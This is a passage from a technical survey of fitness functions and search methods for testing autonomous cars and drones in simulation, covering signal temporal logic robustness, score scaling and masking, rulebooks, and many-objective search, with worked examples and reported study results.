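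Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024) give an example in *SimADFuzz* of what the minimum distance leaves out. At a T-junction, a car going straight on brakes for a car turning left and comes within 5 metres of it. A moment later it brakes again for a third car and comes within 7 metres. The minimum distance is 5 metres, the same as it would be without the third car. Yang and colleagues argue that the search should favour such a crowded scene, because a small change could turn either encounter into a collision. Their tool uses a neural network to predict how likely a violation is from the whole sequence.

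Even the minimum is only the smallest value the program recorded. Li and colleagues took four readings per second, because each one paused the simulation. If the gap between two cars closes at 20 metres per second, it shrinks by 5 metres from one reading to the next, and the cars may be closest between the two.

Scoring a run by its worst moment works for a requirement that must always hold, such as keeping a distance from other cars, but not for one that must be met only once, such as reaching the destination. Signal temporal logic lets engineers specify in the requirement whether a condition must hold always or only once, and the score, called robustness, is derived from that requirement.

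### Making sure the intended situation happens

Testers often want to examine one particular manoeuvre. *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes a motorway scenario with an ego vehicle and three other cars. The ego vehicle comes up behind a slow car and moves into the middle lane behind a second car, just as a third car moves into that lane behind the ego vehicle. The search can vary ten numbers, such as starting positions and speeds, but most combinations don't produce this situation. The ego vehicle may stay in its lane, or the third car may change lanes several seconds late.

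If the search minimises distance alone, it may find a close call unrelated to the lane change. Hauer and colleagues therefore offer templates that testers can combine.

The first template scores safety. It is the difference between the actual distance and a safe distance that changes with speed:

f = minₜ (d(t) − safeDist(t))

In the last row of the motorway table, for example, a negative value means the car came too close, so the score also serves as the test oracle.

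The other templates check whether the intended situation occurred. The position template returns the distance between the ego vehicle and another car if the ego vehicle is ahead at a moment when it should be behind, and zero otherwise. The timing template measures the time between two events that should happen together.

A graded penalty ranks the runs that miss the intended situation by how close they came to it. Giving all of them the same bad score would be simpler, but searching among them would then be no better than random selection.

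To combine the templates, Hauer and colleagues nest them and add a large number at each outer level, so that no run can beat one that got further. With their offsets, which are powers of ten, the motorway scenario gives scores like these:

| What happened | Score |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle never changed lanes | infinite |
| It changed lanes 30 m ahead of the second car, not behind it | 100,030 |
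| It was behind the second car, but the third car moved in 12 m ahead of it | 10,012 |
| All positions were right, but the lane changes were 4 s out of step | 1,004 |
| Everything was as intended, with 6 m beyond the safe distance | 6 |
| Everything was as intended, but the gap was 1 m too small | −1 |

The search first works towards the right situation and then towards danger within it. In the top row, all scenarios without a lane change get the same score. Hauer and colleagues accept this because many random scenarios include a lane change, so the search soon finds one.

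They report that they could build suitable scores for all 24 types of motorway collision and near-collision from an earlier analysis of real driving data. This is good evidence that the templates can describe many situations. But their argument that the system is safe if even the worst-case scenario has a positive score holds only if the search has found the worst case, which it can't guarantee.

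### The drone versions

*Understanding safety for unmanned aerial vehicles in urban environments* (Schmidt, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021) extends this approach to drones. *Testing the Safe Behavior of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schmidt, 2023; doctoral thesis, Technical University of Munich) gives the formulas and experiments in detail.

Drones pose a problem that cars mostly don't, because there may be no rule for how close they may fly. Rules at the time kept drones 30 to 50 metres from people and buildings, depending on the country, which is no use for a drone that delivers a parcel to the door. Schmidt therefore uses three scores:

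- With a required distance s, the score is minₜ (d(t) − s(t)), as for cars.
- Without one, if the drone flies around or over an obstacle, the score is the minimum clearance, minₜ d(t).
- Without one, if it flies through a gap or under something, the score is the width of the gap.

Each score is infinite if the intended situation doesn't occur, for example if there is no gap. Here too, scenarios without that situation all get the same score, so this approach works well only if enough of the first scenarios produce it.

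Schmidt tested the open-source PX4 autopilot with its obstacle avoidance in four situations, running two searches per situation, each with 200 simulated flights. The first search used a required distance of 1 metre, and the second used none.

| Situation | Flights closer than 1 m, first search | Closest approach, first search | Result of second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around a row of trees | 38 | 0.05 m | 22 flights closer than 1 m, closest 0.53 m |
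| Over a shop | 4 | 0.82 m | 7 flights closer than 1 m, closest 0.35 m |
| Between two rows of trees | 4 | 0.18 m | narrowest gap flown 3.76 m |
| Under a bridge | 62 | 0.16 m | narrowest gap flown 3.02 m |

The results in the first two rows differ only by chance. Subtracting a constant 1 metre from the clearance doesn't change the order of any two flights, so both scores guide the search in the same way. One search came within 5 centimetres of the trees and the other within 53, so a single search of 200 flights is evidently too short to give a reliable worst case.

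The gap score is unusual because it measures the surroundings instead of the flight. The drone's behaviour affects the score only through whether it flew through the gap. The search therefore looks for the narrowest gap that the drone will attempt, and a person has to judge whether it got through safely. In the 3.76-metre gap, the drone sank towards the wider space between the tree trunks, landed by mistake, turned round on the ground and took off again. Its flight looked safe in gaps of 4.77 metres or more between the trees and 4.53 metres or more under the bridge.

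### Adding scores together

A vehicle has to meet several requirements at once. The simplest way to search for violations of all of them is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

If the sum has no explicit weights, the units act as weights. Suppose one run has a minimum clearance of 1 metre and a time to collision of 4 seconds, and another has 3 metres and 1 second. Adding metres to seconds gives 5 and 4, so the second run, with the lower sum, looks more dangerous. With clearance in feet, the same runs give 7.3 and 10.8, and the first looks more dangerous. PAFOT's score has this problem, since it combines two distances with a time to collision and the time the run took.

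DriveFuzz has a similar score. According to Yang and colleagues, it combines the number of hard accelerations, hard braking events, hard turns and skids with 1 divided by the minimum distance in metres. One more hard braking event therefore changes the total by 1, while cutting the minimum distance from 5 metres to 1 metre changes it by only 0.8. The search will care more about rough driving than about near misses. (As Yang and colleagues print the formula, the two parts also have opposite signs, so that a near miss cancels out some of the hard braking. That is probably a misprint.)

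Testers can reduce the problem by rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1 before adding. But the result depends on what they use as the top of the scale. *CCFM* divides collision rate and impact speed by the highest value among the methods it compares, so adding another method can change every method's total. Even with equal scales, testers have to decide which scores matter more. *SG-CADVLM* (2026), another scenario generator, gives time to collision and the probability of a collision more weight than closeness. This is reasonable, but it still underrates the danger of fast cars traveling close together.

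Adding the scores together also means that zero no longer separates a pass from a failure. A car that is 0.2 metres over the line and 5 metres from the nearest obstacle has an unweighted total of 4.8, which looks like a comfortable pass even though the car has broken the lane-keeping requirement. The oracle therefore has to check each requirement separately. Many-objective search keeps a separate score for each requirement instead of adding them.

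### Does the choice of score change what the search finds?

Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, compared three scores directly. Their tool uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The actions here are changes to the scene around a moving car, such as sending a pedestrian across the road. Lu and colleagues tried three rewards, all of which rise as the situation gets worse, the opposite of the convention used here:

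- Time to collision, which earns a positive reward below 7 seconds.
- Distance to obstacles, which earns one below 10 metres.
- Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which earns one from 5 m/s³ upwards. Jerk is a measure of how uncomfortable the ride is.

The reward is −1 outside those limits. They trained a separate model for each reward in each of four kinds of weather and ran each model 20 times on each of four roads, with Apollo driving.

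As rewards, time to collision and distance led to similar numbers of collisions, with no significant difference in any weather. Both led to significantly more collisions than jerk in three of the four kinds of weather. In three kinds of weather, the models trained on time to collision even caused higher jerk than the models trained on jerk, probably because a car about to hit something brakes hard. Lu and colleagues recommend time to collision as the best reward overall.

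The models trained on jerk produced more varied tests by both of the study's measures, but one measure is doubtful. It adds up the differences between all pairs of scenarios in a run, then divides by the number of scenarios instead of the number of pairs, so the result tends to rise with the length of the run. A run ends at the first collision, and the jerk models took longer to cause one, so they would have scored higher even with equally varied scenarios. The other measure is the share of the program's actions that were not repeats. Longer runs should lower that share, so the jerk models' lead there is more convincing.

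In the study, replacing a safety score with a comfort score changed what the search found, but swapping one safety score for another made little difference to the number of collisions. The study trained only one model for each combination of reward and weather, so luck in training may explain some of the differences, though the pattern was similar across weather conditions.

How closely two safety scores agree also depends on the traffic. In Lu and colleagues' runs, time to collision and distance had a correlation of only 0.42. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* compared established measures on errors that perception software made in nuScenes, a collection of recorded real drives. Under one of its two ways of checking for collisions, every pair of these measures had a correlation stronger than 0.69, so replacing one with another would change the ranking much less.

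## Scoring requirements written in temporal logic

Each requirement so far needed its own hand-written scoring formula, which took a minimum for keeping a distance and worked differently for arriving. A requirement with a condition and a deadline, such as "if the drone comes within 3 metres of a wall, it must slow down within a second", is harder to score by hand. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a notation for such requirements. Fixed rules turn any requirement written in it into a score.

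### Writing the requirement down

A signal is a quantity that varies during a run, such as the clearance d or the speed v. A predicate compares a signal with a limit, as in d ≥ 1.5, and is true or false at each moment. Engineers join predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and they have three operators for time. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

- always[0, 20] φ: φ is true at every moment of the next 20 seconds.
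- eventually[0, 20] φ: φ is true at one or more moments of the next 20 seconds.
- φ until[0, 20] ψ: ψ becomes true at some moment in the next 20 seconds, and φ is true at every moment before that.

The brackets give a time window, counted from the moment in question. Without brackets, the window is the rest of the run.

Temporal operators can be nested. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022) uses a wind-turbine requirement of the form always[30, 630] eventually[0, 5] (error ≤ 1.6), where the error is the difference in degrees between the commanded and actual blade angles. The error may exceed 1.6 degrees, but it must return to that limit or below within 5 seconds.

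A drone that must keep 1.5 metres of clearance, and must slow below 2 metres per second within a second whenever it is closer than 3 metres, gets this formula:

always (d ≥ 1.5) and always (if d < 3 then eventually[0, 1] (v < 2))

### From the formula to a number

The score of a formula is its robustness, written ρ. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the standard rules for everything except "until". *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) includes the rule for "until". The rules compute the score from the innermost parts of the formula outwards.

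| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| d ≥ 1.5 | the margin, d(t) − 1.5 |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always[a, b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a, b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| φ until[a, b] ψ | for each moment in the window, the smaller of ρ(ψ) then and the lowest ρ(φ) before then; of these, the largest |

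"If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).

Here is the drone's formula on an invented run with one reading per second.

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance d (m) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Speed v (m/s) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| d ≥ 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| not (d < 3) | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
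| v < 2 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| eventually[0, 1] (v < 2) | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| if d < 3 then eventually[0, 1] (v < 2) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |

The last column has two blanks because the one-second deadline falls after the end of the recording. The first clause scores 0.3, the smallest number in its row, and the second scores 0.4. The whole formula gets the smaller of the two, 0.3, so the drone passes.

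At 2 seconds the drone is inside the 3-metre zone and flying too fast, but a second later it has slowed to 1.6 metres per second. If it had still been flying at 2.3 metres per second, the second clause and the whole run would both have scored −0.3.

For "until", suppose a car must stay below 1 metre per second until a pedestrian is at least 3 metres away. At three successive readings the car's speed is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the pedestrian is 1, 2 and 4 metres away. Only the third reading meets the distance condition, with a margin of 1. The lowest speed margin before that reading is 0.7, and the robustness is the smaller of these two margins, 0.7.

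### Searching for a negative number

Falsification is the search for a run that breaks the formula. Zhang and colleagues define the problem with a model M, which turns an input u into a recorded run M(u). The task is to find an input for which

ρ(M(u), φ) < 0.

The search minimises the robustness score and stops when it turns negative. Any optimiser can do this, from simulated annealing to a language model that proposes the next test.

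The score's sign shows whether the formula is true, because every rule in the table keeps positive scores matched to true and negative scores to false. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, which is positive only if both are. "Or" takes the larger, which is positive if at least one is. "Always" and "eventually" do the same over a whole time window, and "not" swaps the sign. So if each predicate's margin has the right sign, the whole formula's score does too. A score of exactly zero doesn't show whether the formula is true. With temporal logic, one number serves as both score and verdict, whereas the emergency-brake test in *OpenSBT* needed a separate pass/fail function.

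The verdict is still only about the formula and the recorded readings, so a brief violation between two readings goes unnoticed.

The best-known falsification tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, work with Simulink, a program for modeling machinery as block diagrams. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from models of car parts, especially one of an automatic transmission. Its inputs are the throttle and, in most versions, the brake over time, and its outputs include vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. These searches change pedal positions instead of roads and pedestrians, but the scores work the same way.

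### Metres against engine revolutions

The minimum compares numbers without regard to their units. Suppose a car must stay at least 1.5 metres from obstacles and keep its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm).

| | Closest obstacle | Margin | Engine peak | Margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 9.5 m | 8 | 3,990 rpm | 10 | 8 |
| Run 2 | 8.5 m | 7 | 2,000 rpm | 2,000 | 7 |

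Run 1 is 10 rpm from a violation, but Run 2 has the lower robustness, so the search builds on Run 2. Engine speed affects the score only when its margin in rpm is a smaller number than the other margin in metres.

When both limits are broken, the problem reverses. A car half a metre too close with its engine 200 rpm over the limit has margins of −0.5 and −200, so its robustness is −200 and the distance no longer affects the score.

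The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its signal. With ranges of 50 metres and 5,000 rpm, Run 1 scores 0.002 and Run 2 scores 0.14, which puts them in the right order. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the sign still shows whether a run met the requirement. As with added scores, though, the choice of range matters. Using 25 metres instead of 50 doubles every clearance margin, so clearance determines the score less often.

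### One instant and one clause

Rescaling does not fix a second defect, which Mehdipour and colleagues call masking. The robustness of the drone's run came from a single reading, the clearance at 3 seconds. If the drone had slowed to only 1.7 metres per second instead of 1.6, the second clause would have dropped from 0.4 to 0.3, but the total would not have changed. A search would therefore not be rewarded for making the drone brake later.

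How the engineer words the requirement affects what gets masked. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, translate requirements that engineers have drawn in Simulink, where a switch block chooses between two conditions. One of their examples limits speed to 50 km/h in third gear or lower and to 200 km/h otherwise. There are two logically equivalent ways to write the switch:

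- (low gear and v < 50) or (not low gear and v < 200)
- (if low gear then v < 50) and (if not low gear then v < 200)

In second gear at 20 km/h, "low gear" has a margin of 3 − 2 = 1 and the speed limit has a margin of 30. The first version scores 1 and the second scores 30. At 45 km/h, the first version still scores 1, but the second scores 5. Both versions are always satisfied or violated together, but only the second version's score guides the search toward higher speeds.

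### Letting every moment count

An average would use the whole run, but a plain average can be positive even when the run breaks the requirement. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this by scoring violated and satisfied formulas differently. They first rescale every signal to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" and "always", if any part is violated, they average the scores of all the parts, counting each satisfied part as zero. If every part is satisfied, they add 1 to each score, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. "Or" and "eventually" use the same rules with the signs reversed.

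Two clauses that score 0.1 and 0.5 give a total of √(1.1 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.28. If the second score falls to 0.4, the total keeps the correct sign but falls to 0.24, whereas the plain minimum would stay at 0.1.

The drawback is that one clause satisfied by a wide margin can make a near miss look safe. A run with clauses at 0.01 and 0.9 scores 0.39, so it looks safer than the run at 0.28, even though its first clause barely holds. If that clause then slips to −0.01, the total drops from 0.39 to −0.005, so the search has little indication beforehand that the run is close to failing.

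Mehdipour and colleagues tested their score on the transmission model. For 30 seconds, the engine had to stay at or below 4,000 rpm and the speed at or below 100. The search chose six throttle settings, each held for 5 seconds.

| | Standard robustness | Average-based |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations to the first violation | 35 | 56 |
| Time to the first violation | 23 s | 27 s |
| Simulations to the lowest score | 107 | 138 |

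The average-based search took 60 percent more simulations to find a failure, but its worst run broke both limits more severely and for longer, which may help an engineer decide what to fix first. However, this score measures how deep and long violations are, so a search that minimises it should find deep, long ones. In addition, the standard score used the raw units in this comparison, so rescaling alone may explain some of the difference.

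Eddeland and colleagues tried another way of including every moment. When two satisfied formulas with robustness x and y are joined by "and", the result is

1 / (1/x + 1/y),

which is the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. Small values dominate it, as they should, and any change in x or y changes the result. For "always", the program adds up the reciprocals of all the readings, weighted by the time between them. Three invented ten-second runs show how this can help or mislead.

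| Robustness at ten readings, one per second | Minimum | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| nine at 3, one at 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| eight at 3, two at 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| nine at 9, one at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The second run has two close calls instead of one, and only the additive score reflects that. The third comes closest to failing, yet the additive score ranks it safest because the rest of the run stays far from failure. Eddeland and colleagues compared the two scores on benchmark models and found that the better choice depended on both the model and the requirement.

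### Credit for being early or late

Robustness measures how far a signal is from its limit, but not how close an event came to its deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) gives the example of an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An airbag that opens after 1 millisecond gets the same score as one that opens after 9.99 milliseconds.

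They add averaged versions of the time operators. Averaged "eventually" is the mean of the scores for every possible deadline up to the real one. If an open airbag counts as 1, the early airbag is open by nine tenths of those deadlines and scores 0.9, while the late one scores 0.001.

This helps the search most when a signal has only two values. Suppose the search has to make the transmission reach fourth gear within 4 seconds, which violates the formula always[0, 4] (not fourth gear). The standard score is the same for a shift at 5 seconds as for no shift. Akazaki and Hasuo add a preference that the car stay out of fourth gear up to 10 seconds. A shift at 7 seconds then scores 0.5 and a shift at 5 seconds scores 0.17, so the search can move toward earlier shifts. The score reaches zero only when the shift comes within the original 4 seconds, so a failure of the extended formula is also a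 failure of the original one.

They compared the two versions with S-TaLiRo's optimiser, allowing up to 1,000 simulations per attempt.

| What the search had to achieve | Success, standard | Success, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the engine below 2,000 rpm for 40 s | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Reach fourth gear within 4 s | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Change gear twice within 0.8 s | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
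| Exceed 85 km/h within 10 s with the engine below 4,500 rpm | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The gains are large where the standard score gave almost no guidance. In the last row, where speed and engine speed already vary continuously, averaging did not change the success rate. Averaging can also slow down an easy search. When the limit for the second gear change was 2 seconds, both versions succeeded every time, but the averaged version needed a mean of 43 simulations, compared with 27 for the standard version.

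### Attacking one clause at a time

A search can also keep the clauses separate. A formula joined by "and" fails if any one clause fails, so the search can try to violate one clause and ignore the rest, but it has to choose which one.

Deciding which clause gets the next simulations is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler dividing coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each clause is a machine, each coin is a short burst of simulations, and the payout is the fraction by which the burst reduces that clause's margin. If one burst cuts the engine's margin from 2,000 rpm to 500 and another cuts the clearance margin from 8 metres to 7, the payouts are 75 percent and 12.5 percent. The units cancel, so the two can be compared directly. The engine clause gets most of the next simulations, but the clearance clause still gets some, because the engine's margin might level off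 just short of zero. The method helps less when clauses are joined by "or", because the search has to break both in the same run.

Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the inputs. They divide the run into time segments and the pedal ranges into regions, such as "throttle in the upper half, brake in the lower half". These choices form a tree, with one level for each segment. To choose a branch, the program calculates

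(1 − R / R_max) + c √(2 ln N / n),

where R is the lowest robustness found in that branch, R_max is the highest such value in the tree, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches with low scores, and the second favours neglected ones. An ordinary optimiser then searches within the chosen region. This makes it easier to escape from a dead end, but R is still the robustness of the whole formula, so scale and masking problems remain.

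### Adding the engineer's own score

An engineer may know that a car is most likely to speed with the throttle open and the brake released, but the formula "always speed < 120" doesn't contain that knowledge. ATheNA, the framework of Formica and colleagues, adds it as a second score:

f = p × f_auto + (1 − p) × f_manual

Here f_auto is the robustness, f_manual is a score the engineer writes, and p sets the balance between them. For the speed limit, f_manual can be the average brake setting minus the average throttle setting, both rescaled. Only f_auto determines whether a run fails, so a poorly chosen f_manual can waste simulations but cannot produce a false alarm.

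Formica and colleagues tested ATheNA on seven models from a 2021 falsification competition, including the transmission, a fuel controller from Toyota, five cars following one another, a wind turbine and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance. The models had 27 requirements, some with two sets of input ranges, which made 39 problems. For each problem and each of seven values of p, they ran 50 searches of up to 300 simulations.

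Formica, who had not written any of the models, spent about five hours studying each one. The team then took about five minutes per requirement to agree on a manual score.

Over all 39 problems, robustness alone found a failure in 57.5 percent of searches and the manual scores alone in 57.3 percent. An equal mix of the two found one in 65.4 percent. The results differed greatly between requirements.

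| Requirement | Robustness alone | Manual alone | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 mph for 20 s (altered input ranges) | 18% | 78% | 78% |
| Once in first gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed below 35 mph for 4 s | 100% | 40% | 96% |
| Five cars stay more than 7.5 apart for 50 s | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| The last two cars regularly stay at least 8 apart for 20 s | 0% | 0% | 6% |

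On 29 of the 39 problems, the equal mix did at least as well as the better of its two parts. In the first-gear case, it did much worse than the manual score alone. On four problems, neither score succeeded alone. The mix solved only one of them, the one in the last row, and in just 3 of 50 searches.

With the best p for each problem, the success rate was 69.4 percent. But Formica and colleagues chose those values after seeing the results, and the best of seven noisy percentages will tend to be too high. The success rate with the equal mix is a fairer estimate of what a tester could expect on a new model.

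The advantage depends on how good the manual scores are. Two undergraduates each wrote scores for six of the problems, taking about six minutes per score. For five of the six, the search found a failure using at least one student's score. But these searches had up to 1,500 simulations, and there was no random search for comparison, so some of the failures may have been easy to find anyway.

Formica and colleagues also tested ATheNA on two larger models. The first was a student-competition model of a hybrid car with 4,775 blocks, whose speed had to stay within 3 km/h of what the driver had demanded 0.7 seconds earlier. ATheNA found no failure in 300 simulations. They then planted a fault by making the threshold for switching from cruising to accelerating 50% higher, and the search exposed it after 12 simulations. The second was a model of a medical ventilator that had to keep the pressure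 in a patient's airways at or below 30 centimetres of water. After 8 simulations, the search found that the pressure reached 34.3 centimetres when the patient suddenly stopped inhaling. That failure was not planted, but the model is a demonstration from Simulink's maker, and nobody had claimed it was correct. Neither study included a search without the manual score, so they show that ATheNA can handle larger models but not that adding the manual score helped.

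### Ranking the rules

Under all these scores, a run fails if it breaks any clause, but a driver sometimes has to break one rule to keep another. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. A formula that requires both "never hit anyone" and "stay in your lane" would count this as a failure.

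ScenicRules is a benchmark with 19 driving rules and an order of priority, which Chang and colleagues call a rulebook. Each rule has a violation score with the opposite sign to robustness, so a positive score means the rule was broken, and a higher score is worse. For a collision with a pedestrian, the score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian gains. For leaving the road, the score is the area of the car that is off the road plus the square of the car's distance from the road. The distance term is included because the area stops growing once the whole car is off the road.

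To score a whole run, the program gives each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and adds up the weights of the broken rules. Each rule therefore weighs more than all the rules below it combined. With four rules, where "no collision" is first, another rule is second, and left and right clearance are tied at the bottom, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that hits something and also passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9. A car that breaks every rule except "no collision" scores 6, which is better than the 8 for a collision alone.

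The total has no scale problem, since it contains no metres or revolutions, and every broken rule adds to it. But it doesn't reflect how badly a rule is broken, so passing a centimetre too close adds as much as passing a metre too close. Like time in violation, the total is also zero for every run that breaks no rules, so it can't guide a search to its first failure.

Nineteen rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so Chang and colleagues sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups. A tester can then move a whole group at once, for example by ranking progress above road markings when the vehicle is an ambulance.

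The rulebook's order was checked against human judgement in 92 traffic situations where people had chosen the better of two ways to drive. The rulebook agreed with the majority 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for a random forest trained on such choices and about 84 percent for a typical person. This is a good result for a rulebook that was not trained on these answers, but the comparison left out progress and comfort because the data did not cover them.

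By default, the clearance rules for other vehicles score a run by its worst violation. When Chang and colleagues used the sum of all violations instead, on the same data, the rulebook's preference changed in only six cases, and its agreement with people stayed at about 81 percent. Checking only whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road changed 69 preferences and lowered the agreement to 79 percent.

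They then ran two drivers through 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 based on collision reports, with 30 simulations of each. A bandit method chose the parameters. One driver followed a planned path by fixed rules, and the other had learned by trial and error. Between 77 and 99 percent of the runs in each set broke at least one rule, so pass or fail alone gave little information, and the ranking separated the drivers better. In the collision-report scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based driver broke a rule in 99 percent of runs and the trained one in 97 percent. But on a scale where 1 means a run broke every rule, their average totals were 0.47 and 0.25.

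## How the search uses the scores to choose the next test

The genetic algorithm in the pedestrian example chose its next tests by combining and altering the best ones so far. Other searches use the same scores in other ways, and they differ mainly in what they store between simulations and how many simulations each step needs.

Greedy search works from one scenario at a time. It creates variants by raising or lowering one number slightly, simulates them all and keeps the one with the best score. A scenario with 15 numbers has 30 variants, so each move takes an hour if a simulation takes two minutes. When no variant scores better than the current scenario, the search starts again from a random one.

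Simulated annealing also stores one scenario, but it tries only one neighbour per step. It always accepts a better neighbour, and it accepts one that is worse by Δ with probability

exp(−Δ / T),

where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. Suppose the current scenario has a clearance score of 1.0 metre and the neighbour scores 1.3. The program accepts the neighbour with a probability of 55 percent at T = 0.5 and 0.2 percent at T = 0.05. Early on, the search can therefore climb out of a dead end, and later it settles.

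| Method | What it stores | How it picks the next scenario | Simulations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | nothing | independent draw | 1 |
| Greedy search | one scenario | best neighbour | up to 2 per variable |
| Simulated annealing | one scenario, a temperature | random neighbour, sometimes a worse one | 1 |
| Genetic algorithm | a population | crossover and mutation of good scenarios | one per child |
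| Particle swarm | a population, with each member's velocity and best past position | moves each member towards its own best position and the best of the others | one per member |
| Reinforcement learning | learned values for actions | highest-valued action at each moment of a run | one run for many actions, but many runs to train |
| Language model | a description of the problem and recent results | writes the next list of numbers | 1 |

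### Comparing scenarios with several scores

Most of these methods have to compare two scenarios and pick the better one, which is easy with one score. With several scores, adding them up again mixes metres with seconds, so the usual solution is to compare scenarios by Pareto dominance. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) defines one scenario as dominating another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In the four invented scenarios below, a lower score is again closer to a violation.

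| Scenario | Clearance score (m) | Lane score (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.3 | 0.5 |

B dominates D because it is lower in both columns. No scenario dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front. Clearances are compared only with clearances, and lane margins only with lane margins, so changing one column from metres to feet makes no difference.

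NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that testers often use, sorts its whole population into layers. The front is the top layer, the front of the remaining scenarios is the second, and so on. Within a layer, it ranks scenarios higher if their scores are farther from their neighbours'.

This sorting breaks down when there are many requirements. If the scores were unrelated, one of two scenarios would dominate the other with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵐ for m scores, which is one pair in two with two scores and one in 512 with ten. In a population of 50, only four or five scenarios would be on the front with two scores, but more than 47 would be with ten, so selection would be close to random. Real scores are partly related, so the front grows more slowly as requirements are added, but it still grows.

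A Pareto front also includes compromises such as scenario B, which comes fairly close to breaking two requirements but breaks neither. A tester would usually prefer two scenarios, one that breaks the clearance requirement and one that breaks the lane requirement.

### One target for each way to fail

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) presents FITEST, a search that keeps every target separate. The paper tests a self-driving system from the company IEE with four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. All four send commands to the brakes and throttle, and an integration component selects which command gets through. If cruise control tells the car to speed up just as pedestrian protection tells it to brake, the component may select the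 wrong command. The car can then hit someone even though every feature works correctly, which is called a feature interaction failure.

FITEST pairs each safety requirement with each branch in the integration component's code, and each pair is one objective. With the system's five requirements and, say, 20 branches (IEE kept the real code confidential), there would be 100 objectives. Each has a score from 0 to 3 that falls in stages.

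| Score | What has happened in the run |
|---|---|
| above 2 | The component has not yet taken this branch. |
| above 1, up to 2 | It has taken the branch but has not replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one. |
| above 0, up to 1 | It has done so, but the car still meets the requirement. |
| 0 | The car has broken the requirement. |

Within a stage, the program converts each distance x to x / (x + 1), so the result stays below 1. In the last stage, a pedestrian 3 metres from the car gives 0.75 and one at 1 metre gives 0.5. The stages work like the nested templates of Hauer and colleagues, but use the software's internal decisions instead of positions on a motorway.

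When a scenario brings an objective to zero, the program copies the scenario into an archive and drops that objective. For each remaining objective, it keeps only the scenario with the lowest score. One scenario may be the best for several objectives, so the population is never larger than the number of remaining objectives and usually shrinks. This is meant to reduce the number of simulations. In early trials, MOSA, the algorithm that FITEST adapts, needed more than 24 hours for ten generations with its usual population of 50.

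Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran FITEST for 12 hours at a time, with 20 repeats, on two versions of the system. They compared the staged score with two simpler ones. They counted a failure only if the car passed the same scenario when the responsible feature controlled it alone.

| Score | Failures, version 1 | Failures, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branch and requirement only | 2.1 | 2.8 |
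| Branch only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The search covered every branch of the integration component with all three scores, so running all the code was not enough to expose its faults. IEE's engineers examined four randomly chosen failures. They had not known about any of them, agreed that interactions were the cause and saw ways to fix them. Because all three scores were used with the same algorithm, the experiment supports the staged score but doesn't show that FITEST's archive or shrinking population works better than another algorithm or random testing.

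### Combinations of broken requirements

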